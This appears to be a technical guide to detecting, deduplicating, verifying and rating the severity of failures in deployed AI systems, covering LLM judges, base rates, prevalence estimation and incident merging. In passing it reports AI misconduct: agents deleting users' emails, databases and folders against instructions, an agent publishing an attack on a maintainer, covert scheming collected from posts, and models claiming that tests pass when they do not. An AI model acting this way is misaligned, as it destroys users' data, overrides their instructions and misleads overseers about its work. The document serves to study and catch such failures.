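The program investigates a conversation if its highest signal score is at least 0.7. It also investigates every tool failure. A correction with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 and passes, while a repeat needs a confidence of at least 0.875. If a user is plainly angry, changes the subject and then gives up, the conversation has three signals, each with a weight of 0.5. Because only the highest score counts, the conversation cannot score above 0.5, however confident the model is.

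*TRACER* (2026), a separate project despite its name, offers some support for taking the highest value. It found that adding or multiplying signals diluted the strong ones when predicting which agent sessions would fail. But looking for certain signals is pointless if they can never pass the threshold. A team could let two or three weak signals together trigger a check and see how many real failures that adds. Zhao and colleagues also treat giving up as a full-weight signal in one place and a half-weight signal in another, and the weight determines whether anyone ever investigates a user who just leaves.

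TRACE then tries to find out where the agent went wrong. In one test case, a user asks an agent to process an invoice for $45,000. The agent's instructions say that invoices under $50,000 can follow the standard route, but the company has since lowered the limit to $25,000. The agent skips the purchasing department and the user corrects it. TRACE handles this in three steps:

1. It states the gap between what the user expected and what the agent did.
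2. It reads the agent's record backwards from the final answer, through the database results and the agent's reasoning, to the earliest step that explains the gap. Here, that is the outdated instruction file.
3. A separate agent opens the file to check whether the information is wrong or missing, and proposes an edit for a person to review.

Reading the log backwards helps because later steps often only pass an error along. In this case, the database marked the invoice as needing review, but the agent's instructions didn't include checking for that mark.

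On 60 artificial failures, TRACE named the right step in 72.7 percent of cases and had it among its top three in 85 percent. (No whole number out of 60 gives 72.7 percent, so the figure may be an average over several runs or leave some cases out.) TRACE also separated the 60 failures from 15 successful conversations perfectly, but so did a plain prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied. These detection results are very weak evidence about real traffic, because users in the artificial conversations corrected the agent clearly, and the results with real ChatGPT users suggest that many people don't.

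### Failures that leave no complaint

A user who believes a false answer has no reason to repeat the question, correct the model or complain. Searches based on users' reactions are therefore more likely to find answers that are annoying to read than errors that users don't notice. Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback and found that 34 percent were too long or repetitive, 25 percent were incomplete and 11 percent contained factual errors.

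Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that users don't react to. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found some kind of failure in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12 percent were visible and 9 percent mixed. The three most common patterns were:

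- The walkaway: the user stops before reaching their goal.
- The silent mismatch: the model answers a slightly different question, and neither side remarks on it.
- The confidence trap: the model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.

The 79 percent figure depends heavily on conversation length. In 63 percent of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had almost no opportunity to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50 percent. That is the better figure for a product where people usually reply, but even there a search for complaints would miss about half of the failures.

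Nobody checked the labels against human judgments, and they may be too strict. By comparison, students who used MonitrLLM reported that 23 percent of their conversations had failed. Three models first tagged each message with signals such as "user expresses frustration". Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged the conversation from a summary of those tags, without seeing the transcript. The two agreed more when they read the summary (kappa of 0.84) than when they read the transcript (0.62), but an error in the tags would lead both to the same wrong answer because they read the same summary.

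Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern was out of date by giving 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because these conversations contained no second message from the user.

A search for silent failures has to examine the answer itself. Some of them show up in the transcript. *A paradox of AI fluency*, which reproduces the definitions of these patterns, advises looking for incompatible claims in different answers, or for a walkaway, in the words of *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a conversation "ending without natural closure". A confident false statement may contain no such clue, so the team has to check it against something outside the conversation:

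- Look up every cited court case or article in a catalogue.
- Run the code that the model wrote.
- Compare "all tests pass" with the recorded output of the tests.
- Recalculate a quoted price from the items in the customer's basket.
- Give a second model access to reliable sources and have it check the factual claims.

The first four checks can be exact and take little compute, but each covers only one kind of failure. The last covers much more but is sometimes wrong. Teams should probably apply these checks first in fields where users seldom object. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken.

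### How LLM judges err, and how to audit them

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to classify or score another model's outputs. Judges tend to rate outputs too favorably. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to distinguish 1,000 answers that users had liked from 1,000 that they had not.

| Judge | Liked answers recognised | Disliked answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% |
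| Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the 26 | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| A model trained on users' feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Predicting someone else's satisfaction is hard for people too. Three people with experience in customer service call centres judged 50 cases each and got 66 to 74 percent right overall. Of the prompts tested, the most consistently helpful one told the judge to first consider who the user was and what they wanted, which added about 4.5 percentage points on average. Offering a "neutral" option made the judgments worse, because judges chose it for bad answers that were hard to classify.

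Half of the test answers were bad, a share rarely seen in real traffic. Suppose a team gives Opus 4.7 a batch of 10,000 answers, 2 percent of them bad. At the rates in the table, the model would flag 123 of the 200 bad answers and about 1,070 of the 9,800 good ones, so only about one flag in ten would point to a bad answer.

Judges can also favour answers from related models. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.2 chose answers from OpenAI's models over rivals' 76 to 83 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly favoured Google's. Claude Opus 4.7 usually preferred other companies' answers. A company that uses the same model to run its product and to judge it should therefore also try at least one judge from another developer.

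Sometimes the judge finds a failure but the system around it loses the finding. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 scripted conversations, the automatic check flagged nothing, while a human reader confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge behind the check could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies, though it could also write a note about a suspected bug.

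In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote such notes for 125. Of these, 114 described problems with the basket or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 as faults of brand tone because no category fitted. None of the notes had any effect, because the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Nobody had connected it to the judge's scores, so a better judge would not have helped.

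Other defects are hard to see because the evidence is spread over several messages. One scripted customer asks what is in the basket, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reader has to compare the allergy with the basket to tell whether the agent responded well. A judge that scores only the last reply may find it polite and miss the defect. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the state of the basket before and after each message, though they haven't tested this.

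An audit should start with at least two people labelling a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. When two readers labelled 80 of the coffee conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The team can then calculate the judge's precision and recall for each type of failure, since a good average can hide a type that the judge never catches. The team should also send a few known failures through the whole system to check whether anyone receives an alert, which would have revealed the coffee company's problem in an afternoon.

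### A worked example: one serious failure in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 conversations contain a serious failure. The team runs a detector that takes little compute and flags 90 percent of the conversations with a serious failure (its recall) and 1 percent of the rest (its false-positive rate).

- Real failures flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
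- Total flagged: 10,890

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations are real failures, or 8.3 percent. The detector is good by most standards, but harmless conversations outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real cases. This is called the base-rate problem. Reading all of the flagged conversations would take about 900 hours at five minutes each.

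The team therefore has a stronger classifier reread the 10,890. Suppose it has 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

- Real failures kept: 900 × 0.9 = 810
- False alarms kept: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

About 80 percent of the remaining 1,010 conversations contain real failures, and people could read them all in about 84 hours. But the two programs together missed 190 failures.

This calculation assumes that the two programs make independent errors, which is optimistic. If both are language models, they may well misclassify the same conversations. If the classifier keeps 20 percent of the detector's false alarms instead of 2 percent, it passes on about 2,000 harmless conversations, and real failures fall from 80 to 29 percent of what it passes on. The team can measure the classifier's error rate by testing it on conversations that the detector has flagged, because error rates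 measured on ordinary traffic may not apply to them.

### Recovering the true prevalence

The detector flagged 1.089 percent of conversations, about eleven times the true failure rate of 0.1 percent. A team that knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how solving this equation leads to the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978. For a failure rate, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it as:

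prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. In practice, the team has to estimate recall and the false-positive rate from a calibration set of conversations that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

That estimate has to be extremely precise for rare failures. Suppose the team runs the detector on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless and it flags 100. The estimated false-positive rate is then 1 percent, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Putting 0.8 percent into the formula gives a prevalence of 0.32 percent, more than three times too high, and putting in 1.2 percent gives a negative prevalence. The same uncertainty hardly matters for a common failure. If the true prevalence were 10 percent, the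 formula would give between 9.8 and 10.2 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a very small number. It considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's flag rates in the full traffic and in that set. But a calibration set of ordinary size may contain no examples of a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

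The correction suits common events better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The study used these error rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, and varied the rates at random 10,000 times to measure the uncertainty. This required assuming that the error rates were the same for all pairs. A platform that calibrated its detector on English chats and applied it to agent sessions in Thai would be making the same assumption.

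No formula helps if the detector flags nothing, as with the coffee agent. The corrected prevalence is then zero or negative, whatever the truth.

### Estimating what the detector misses

For a rare failure, it is usually better to read a sample from each group that the software has created. In the worked example there are three:

| Group | Conversations | Real failures | Sample read | Failures expected in sample |
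|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the classifier | 1,010 | 810 | 200 | 160 |
| Flagged, then rejected | 9,880 | 90 | 500 | about 5 |
| Never flagged | 989,110 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.3 |

The team doesn't know the numbers in the "real failures" column and has to estimate them from the samples. If it finds 160 failures in a sample of 200 conversations that the classifier kept, the whole kept group contains about 808. Five failures in a sample of 500 rejected conversations suggest about 99 more in the rejected group, although with so few cases the true number could easily be half or double that.

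The team will probably find no failures in its sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations. Even then, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent, which would mean up to 989 missed failures. The team can say it has evidence of about 900 failures and there might be twice as many. It would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the 100 missed failures.

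The team can find more of the missed failures by sampling conversations that the detector almost flagged. Many detectors give each conversation a score, and the team sets the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Suppose 20,000 conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain four failures on average, enough to show that the threshold is too high. The team should still read some conversations with low scores, because a detector that can't recognise a type of failure will give low scores to conversations that contain it.

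The team can also check the detector against user reports. If staff have confirmed 50 reports of this failure and the detector flagged 35 of those conversations, its recall on reported cases is about 70 percent. Recall is probably lower when users don't complain, since a detector that relies on complaints will miss more of those cases. To estimate recall there, the team can insert known false answers into copies of ordinary conversations, leave out any user reaction, and count how many the detector finds.

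## Merging, checking and counting reports

A company that collects user reports and searches its logs soon has thousands of items. Many describe the same failure, and some are mistaken. Staff have to turn them into a list of distinct failures and work out how likely each one is to be real and how many people it has affected.

With a few dozen reports, people can do the work in a spreadsheet. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of usability testing, a researcher numbered every reported problem and labelled it a defect, a false alarm or a duplicate, noting which earlier problem each duplicate repeated. Two experts then reviewed the labels, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus. Staff should link duplicates to the earlier report rather than delete them, because the tenth report of a failure may be the only one with a transcript.

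Some reports also need splitting. *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025) examined 812 reports in Defects4J, a research collection of software bugs, and found 29 that each covered more than one bug, for a total of 66 bugs. Counting each of those reports as one bug would miss 37. A user report such as "It deleted my folder and then said it hadn't" also describes two failures, which may need separate fixes.

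### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, sorted a much larger collection of reports. They searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for evidence of scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly disobeying an instruction.

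| Stage | What happened | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | A search for posts that mention AI, use words of deceit or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screen | A cheap language model dropped posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Score | Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images and gave 0 to 9 points; posts with at least 5 stayed | 895 posts |
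| Merge | Three rounds of grouping | 698 incidents |

The researchers told the cheap model to favour recall by keeping borderline posts, because nobody looks again at a post it wrongly drops, while a false alarm only means one more reading by the stronger model. But they told the stronger model to choose the lower score when in doubt. To earn 5 points, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that made scheming or something like it more likely than an ordinary explanation.

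The merging went as follows:

1. Similar wording: a program compared one-or-two-sentence summaries of the posts by the words and two-word phrases they shared. This reduced 895 posts to 809 groups.
2. Same product and same act: the program joined groups that named, for example, both Claude and deleted data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups.
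3. Review: the researchers' method called for a manual check of every group with three or more posts. The corrections brought the total to 698. The paper's list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this "manual review", so a model seems to have done at least part of it.

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one event, in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop. Without merging, that event would have made up an eighth of the results.

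The second round also merged separate incidents. It put six deletions by Claude into one group, although they had happened to different users between December and March. One user had lost a database, another a Downloads folder. They were grouped because the program chains matches. If post A resembles B and B resembles C, it puts all three together, even when A and C have little in common and are more than 60 days apart. The review separated the six deletions.

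It then overcorrected elsewhere, splitting five posts about Replit into five incidents. By the paper's descriptions, two of them concern the same production database, another two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' agents. The reviewers had treated a long gap between dates as a sign of separate events, but people go on writing about a famous failure for months. The reviewers were also inconsistent, since they kept together 11 posts spanning 90 days about an emptied home folder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the true number of incidents may be slightly higher or lower than 698.

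A developer can avoid some of this trouble by counting both incidents and failure clusters, which are groups of incidents with the same cause. The 112 posts about the emails are 112 reports of one incident. The six deletions by Claude are six incidents, but some of them may belong in one cluster, and an engineer would want to see those together. Counting at only one level would misrepresent one of these two cases.

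### Merging by signature, and what replaced it

Microsoft had this problem in the late 1990s, when its programmers could no longer read crash reports one at a time. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes the system Microsoft built, Windows Error Reporting, which by 2009 covered about a billion computers. When a program crashed, the user's computer made a label from the name of the program, the component that had failed and the exact position of the failure in that component's code. Reports with the same label went into one group, called a bucket.

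Most reports contained only the label, and the server added one to that bucket's count. If the engineers needed more, the server requested a copy of part of the memory from computers that later had the same crash. The servers also used more than 500 other rules to sort the reports, splitting buckets that seemed to mix several bugs and joining buckets that seemed to share one. Programmers started with the largest bucket. In a trial version of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs produced 30 to 50 percent of all error reports.

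According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, Microsoft was 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported by Windows Error Reporting than one reported directly by a person, because the automatic reports recorded the state of the program, while people could describe only symptoms. The engineers could tolerate some wrong merges. If a bucket of merged reports contained two bugs and they fixed the first, reports of the second kept arriving and soon made up most of the bucket. This requires a large flow of reports. If an AI developer merges two failures that each draw three reports a year, the second could stay hidden for a long time.

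One bug can also produce many different exact labels. In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) compared ways of grouping more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs. They already knew which of 50 bugs had caused each crash. Crashwalk, an older tool, groups crashes only if their stack traces (lists of the functions running at the time) match exactly. For one program, it split eight bugs into 825 groups. The GPTrace tool converts stack traces and error messages into embeddings, which places crashes with similar records close together. It made 22 groups for the same program.

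| Average score out of 100 | Exact matching | GPTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Purity: each group contains one bug | 98 | 98 |
| Inverse purity: each bug is in one group | 69 | 94 |
| F-measure: both combined | 76 | 94 |

The gain came entirely from merging duplicates, and on average the embeddings didn't group different bugs together more often. They still performed poorly on the program with eight bugs, where GPTrace's F-measure was only 68.

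A false answer leaves no stack trace, so software has to find duplicate reports of it by comparing what people wrote. *Learning Software Bug Reports* (2025), a literature review, describes the usual method, which scores a new report against old ones by the similarity of their text and by details such as the product. Companies that pay crowds of people to test apps also get many duplicates, often with more information in the screenshot than in the text. *More than a Judge* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents assess such reports, cites a method that groups them using both screenshots and text.

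Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used a language model to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same bug. They wanted to know how many bugs found by coding agents were ones that programmers had later fixed. Comparing every pair would be expensive, since even 1,000 reports form 499,500 pairs, so they worked in two steps:

1. A cheap filter discarded pairs with little in common. In a test with 17,177 pairs it kept 2.7 percent, or about 460, and lost none of the 67 true matches.
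2. Gemini 3.5 Flash read each remaining pair and decided whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other.

Over five runs, the model averaged 98.8 percent precision and 97.6 percent recall. The question is useful for failure reports because ignored and dropped instructions produce the same complaint but need different repairs.

But the bug descriptions in this test included the exact lines of code, which a user reporting that a chatbot invented a court case can't supply. Accuracy on ordinary complaints is probably lower. A team could measure it by having two people label a few hundred pairs of its own reports. The team should also treat early merges as provisional, grouping reports by symptom, product and version until an engineer finds the cause.

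### Did it happen as described?

To check their scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose 52 posts, some with examples of scheming and some without. Two experts scored each post from 0 to 9, and nine language models each scored every post three times. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts, and 0.77 between the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the experts' consensus.

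The model therefore did about as well as a person, but the figures don't show that it did better. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either person's alone and so easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. And the test didn't measure how many good posts the cheap model had already discarded.

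The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of them scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If the model scored those posts one point too high, about three quarters of the incidents should not have been counted.

Fakes are harder to deal with. A link to a shared chat opens the AI company's own copy, which the user can't alter, but an agent's work on somebody's computer usually appears only in a screenshot, which anyone can edit. The researchers had the model give no points to posts without a transcript and mark down jokes, advertising and scams. They acknowledge that a careful forgery could still pass, and suggest contacting the person who posted it. A developer can do better by looking for the session in its own logs.

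Independent accounts help confirm a report when there is no log. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which weren't designed to produce such behaviour. Each of these would be hard to explain if the story were invented.

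The model was also told to assume an ordinary error whenever it was unsure. That makes sense for a study of scheming, but a developer should change it, because ordinary errors are failures too. The 0-to-9 score combines the quality of the evidence with how alarming the behaviour is, so a well-documented minor problem can get the same score as a poorly documented serious one. A developer needs to score credibility separately.

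Reading a report may not be enough to judge it. Paina and colleagues had an AI agent and a person each review 100 of the bugs in their reference list. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, but they had only six rejections in common, and their agreement was only modestly above chance (kappa of 0.29). In another check, AI judges had to show each reported bug happening in the running program. A person who reviewed the 131 cases the judges had settled agreed with them on 93 percent (kappa of 0.77). The two checks asked somewhat different questions, so the comparison is loose, but reviewers probably disagree less about a bug when they can see it happen.

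### Testing what users say is wrong

Users often include a theory about why the system failed. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built a tool called Deblinder for testing such theories. Their example was a program that decides whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. They showed paid online workers photos that the program had got wrong and collected 163 descriptions of why it might have failed. Developers then worked through them:

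1. Deblinder picked out key phrases from the reports and placed phrases with similar meanings near each other on a map, with common ones in larger type.
2. The developer gathered reports that seemed to point to one cause and wrote down a hypothesis, such as "the program misses thin or clear frames".
3. The developer tested it, either by running the program on new photos of people with clear frames or by editing a photo, for instance to darken the frames, and checking whether the answer changed.

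Ten people with experience of machine learning tried the tool. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark or tinted lenses.

The third step is necessary because people report only failures. A program that gets nearly all clear frames right could still draw twenty complaints about them if enough people wear them. The users' explanation can also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames were all wearing their glasses low on the nose, and that confused the program.

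Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the program with 673 extra photos, chosen mainly to match the problems developers had most often suspected. It did better than a version trained with 644 ordinary extra photos at almost every training set size, though the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The method suits tasks where people can see both the input and the mistake. It is less suited to errors like false legal citations, because someone looking at the citation can't see what led the model to invent it.

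Language models have since made the testing easier. Suppose users say that a chatbot gets drug doses wrong when they give a patient's weight in pounds. A model can write 200 questions in kilograms and the same 200 in pounds. If the chatbot gets 4 wrong in the first set and 30 in the second, the users were right about the pattern, and the engineers have questions that trigger the failure. The AI judges in *PROBE* go further by writing and running their own demonstration of each suspected bug.

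### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

The Codex language-switching bug was so rare that even 100 runs without it would have been weak evidence that it was absent. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *p*) runs, rounded up.

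| Share of runs that fail | Chance that 20 runs all look fine | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Suppose staff think that a report is 70 percent likely to be true and that the failure, if real, occurs in 1 percent of runs. After 20 runs without the failure, they should still consider the report 66 percent likely to be true (0.7 × 0.82 ÷ (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3)). After 299 such runs, the probability drops to 10 percent, and closing the report begins to look reasonable.

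That assumes the engineer's setup could produce the failure. If there is a 50 percent chance that it couldn't, because the version, the settings or an earlier part of the conversation was different, 299 runs without a failure lower the probability only from 70 to about 55 percent. More runs would hardly help, because the remaining doubt is mostly about the setup. The engineer would do better to spend the time finding out which version the user had.

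Even ordinary software doesn't always fail again when given the same input. Herter and colleagues had the exact inputs that had crashed their test programs, but they couldn't reproduce the crash for 4 of the 54 known bugs. With AI systems, the cause may also lie in the servers, as with Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025, and an exact copy of the prompt won't reproduce a server fault.

Reproducing a failure mainly helps developers find the cause and, later, test a repair. If the log shows the command that deleted a user's folder, they don't need to reproduce the deletion to believe the user. A sensible rule is to mark a report "not reproduced", record the number of runs and the setup, and reopen it if a second report of the same failure arrives. Closing it as "invalid" would lose that information.

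### Telling a real rise from noise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts on X that passed the cheap model's screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI on the site therefore doesn't fully explain the increase in incidents.

More use of AI might explain the increase in reports. The study has no figure for how many conversations or agent sessions took place, so it can't give a rate. If people ran one million agent sessions in the first month and five million in the last, the rate would be 65 per million at the start and 64 per million at the end, and the increase wouldn't mean that any model was behaving worse. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months, so a large increase in use is quite plausible. People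 may also have become more willing to post screenshots. The researchers acknowledge these possibilities and say that transcripts alone can't establish how often a behaviour occurs.

A developer knows how many requests it served, but can still miss a rise in complaints if it looks only at their total. For example, users of a service with 100,000 requests a day might normally complain about 1 percent of them. A fault then affects 0.8 percent of requests, about the share that Anthropic's routing error misdirected at first, and users complain about 10 percent of those. Total complaints rise only from 1,000 to about 1,070 a day.

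| | Requests | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty servers | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All other servers | 99,200 | 992 | 1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,072 | 1.07% |

On a normal day the service would get about 1,000 complaints, and chance alone would often move that by 30 or so either way. Weekends, outages and news stories would move it further, so a total of 1,072 would hardly stand out. But staff would expect 8 complaints from the faulty servers and get 80, an increase that chance can't explain.

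Splitting the data into more groups produces more false alarms. A team that compares every combination of server, version and country might check 1,000 groups a day. If it raises an alarm whenever a group's count is so high that chance alone would produce it only one day in 1,000, it will get about one false alarm a day. The team can require the count to stay high for two days, which removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the real ones.

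The number of reports can also overstate how many people are affected. In February 2007, a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash, restart and crash again. Reports of the crash to Microsoft's system rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, but they came from relatively few computers, one of which sent 27,000. Microsoft released a fix through its update service, and within three days the reports had fallen below 100,000 a day.

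Staff should count the affected accounts as well as the messages. A jump in complaints can come from a new feedback button or a news story that makes people more likely to report. To check whether the failure itself has become more common, staff can compare random samples of conversations from before and after the jump.

### Reporting ratios from drug safety

Medicine regulators have long had to identify dangers from reports without knowing how many people took a drug or how many didn't report a side effect. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare with their own approach, lets patients report suspected reactions themselves. Analysts often check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

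The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a company has these reports:

| | Deleted files | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Other versions | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 |

Deletions make up 10 percent of reports about the new version and 2.5 percent of reports about the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4. The similar reporting odds ratio divides the odds instead: (40 ÷ 360) ÷ (100 ÷ 3,900) = 4.3. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when the proportional ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic (which tests whether chance could explain the difference) is at least 4.

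Microsoft's engineers reasoned similarly about a puzzling group of Windows crashes. They noticed that 96 percent of the affected computers ran one company's device driver, a far higher share than among computers that reported other errors. The company investigated and found a bug in the driver that corrupted memory.

The ratio is only a reason to look further, and it can mislead. If the new version is also slow and draws 1,600 complaints about that, deletions fall to 40 out of 2,000 reports, or 2 percent. The ratio drops from 4 to 0.8, although just as many people have lost files. A version that fails twice as often in every way gets a ratio of 1. A news story about deleted files can push the ratio up by prompting reports from people who would otherwise not have sent one. The ratio can also rise simply because customers use the new version more for work on files.

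Drug regulators accept these limits because they often have no reliable count of how much a drug is used. An AI developer that keeps logs can count requests, so it should normally use failures per request. The ratios are more useful to people who see only the reports, such as the editors of an incident database or the developer of an open model that others run on their own machines.

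## Rating how severe a failure is

After staff merge the reports and judge which failures are real, someone has to rate how bad a single occurrence of each failure is.

### What the rating should cover

A rater needs answers to six questions:

- Kind of harm: did the failure affect someone's health, money, work, privacy or legal rights?
- Size: how much did they lose or suffer?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the harm, and with how much effort?
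- People: how many did this one occurrence affect?
- Vulnerability: were any of them children, ill or in distress?
- Action or speech: did the system do the damage itself, or did it say something that a person then acted on?

The number of people affected each time a failure occurs is different from its prevalence, which is how often it occurs, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that cancels 5,000 customers' orders with one command has failed once and affected 5,000 people. If a chatbot tells 5,000 customers the wrong opening hours, it has failed 5,000 times, affecting one person each time.

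Whether harm can be reversed often deserves more weight than other factors in rating severity. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four systems for scoring software vulnerabilities, reproduces a table that combines harm to public well-being with the importance of the affected system. In that table, irreversible harm gives a "high" result even if the system is unimportant.

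Each kind of severity should be recorded in its own field, because a failure can be severe in one way and mild in another. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of how language models harm disabled people, has separate ratings for how quickly someone has to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Physically dangerous advice, for example, may have no legal consequences.

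### Why credibility and prevalence need their own fields

Suppose a team scores severity, credibility and prevalence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them.

| Failure | Severity | Credibility | Prevalence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts come out in the wrong colours | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Agent empties the home folder | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

A nuisance and a disaster can have the same product. If the only report of the deletion is vague, its credibility might be 1 and its product 5, which ranks it far below the charts. Nobody then looks for the log that would confirm it, so its credibility stays low. If someone finds the log, the product rises to 25, although the deletion is no worse than before.

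Recording severity and credibility in separate fields lets staff see when a report is severe but doubtful and needs checking next. Multiplying the two into a single score hides this, and the 0-to-9 score in the study of scheming posts on X has the same weakness.

### Scales already in use

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and assigns a response to each.

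| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The failure undermines the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Staff check samples from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Hardly any effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

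If two people disagree about whether a failure is "critical", they can ask whether a person must look at it before anyone uses the result, which is an easier question to settle. The scheme also records probability and exposure (how widely and for how long the effects spread) separately from severity.

In the only test, the researchers ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on invented bundles of documents. Fixed rules put 10,210 findings at L3 and 243 at L2, and sent only the L2 findings to people, which reduced the number to review by a factor of 43. This shows how much work sorting can save, but it is weak evidence that the findings were rated correctly. The monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's parts fitted together hid the difference.

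Security teams mostly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score up to 10. Scores below 4 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. The score combines how easy an attack is with its effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake involves no attack, so the criteria for ease of attack don't apply.

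CVSS can also give dangerous agents low severity scores. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages that tell an agent how to do a task. Data exposure scored 1.84 on CVSS and supply-chain risk scored 2.30. The benchmark's own agent-specific score marked both as suspicious, because the skill's instructions could lead an agent to send data out or fetch unsafe code while running. The comparison relies on the benchmark's own judgement of what is dangerous, but the reasoning is sound, because scanning the code alone won't reveal what an agent does after reading the instructions.

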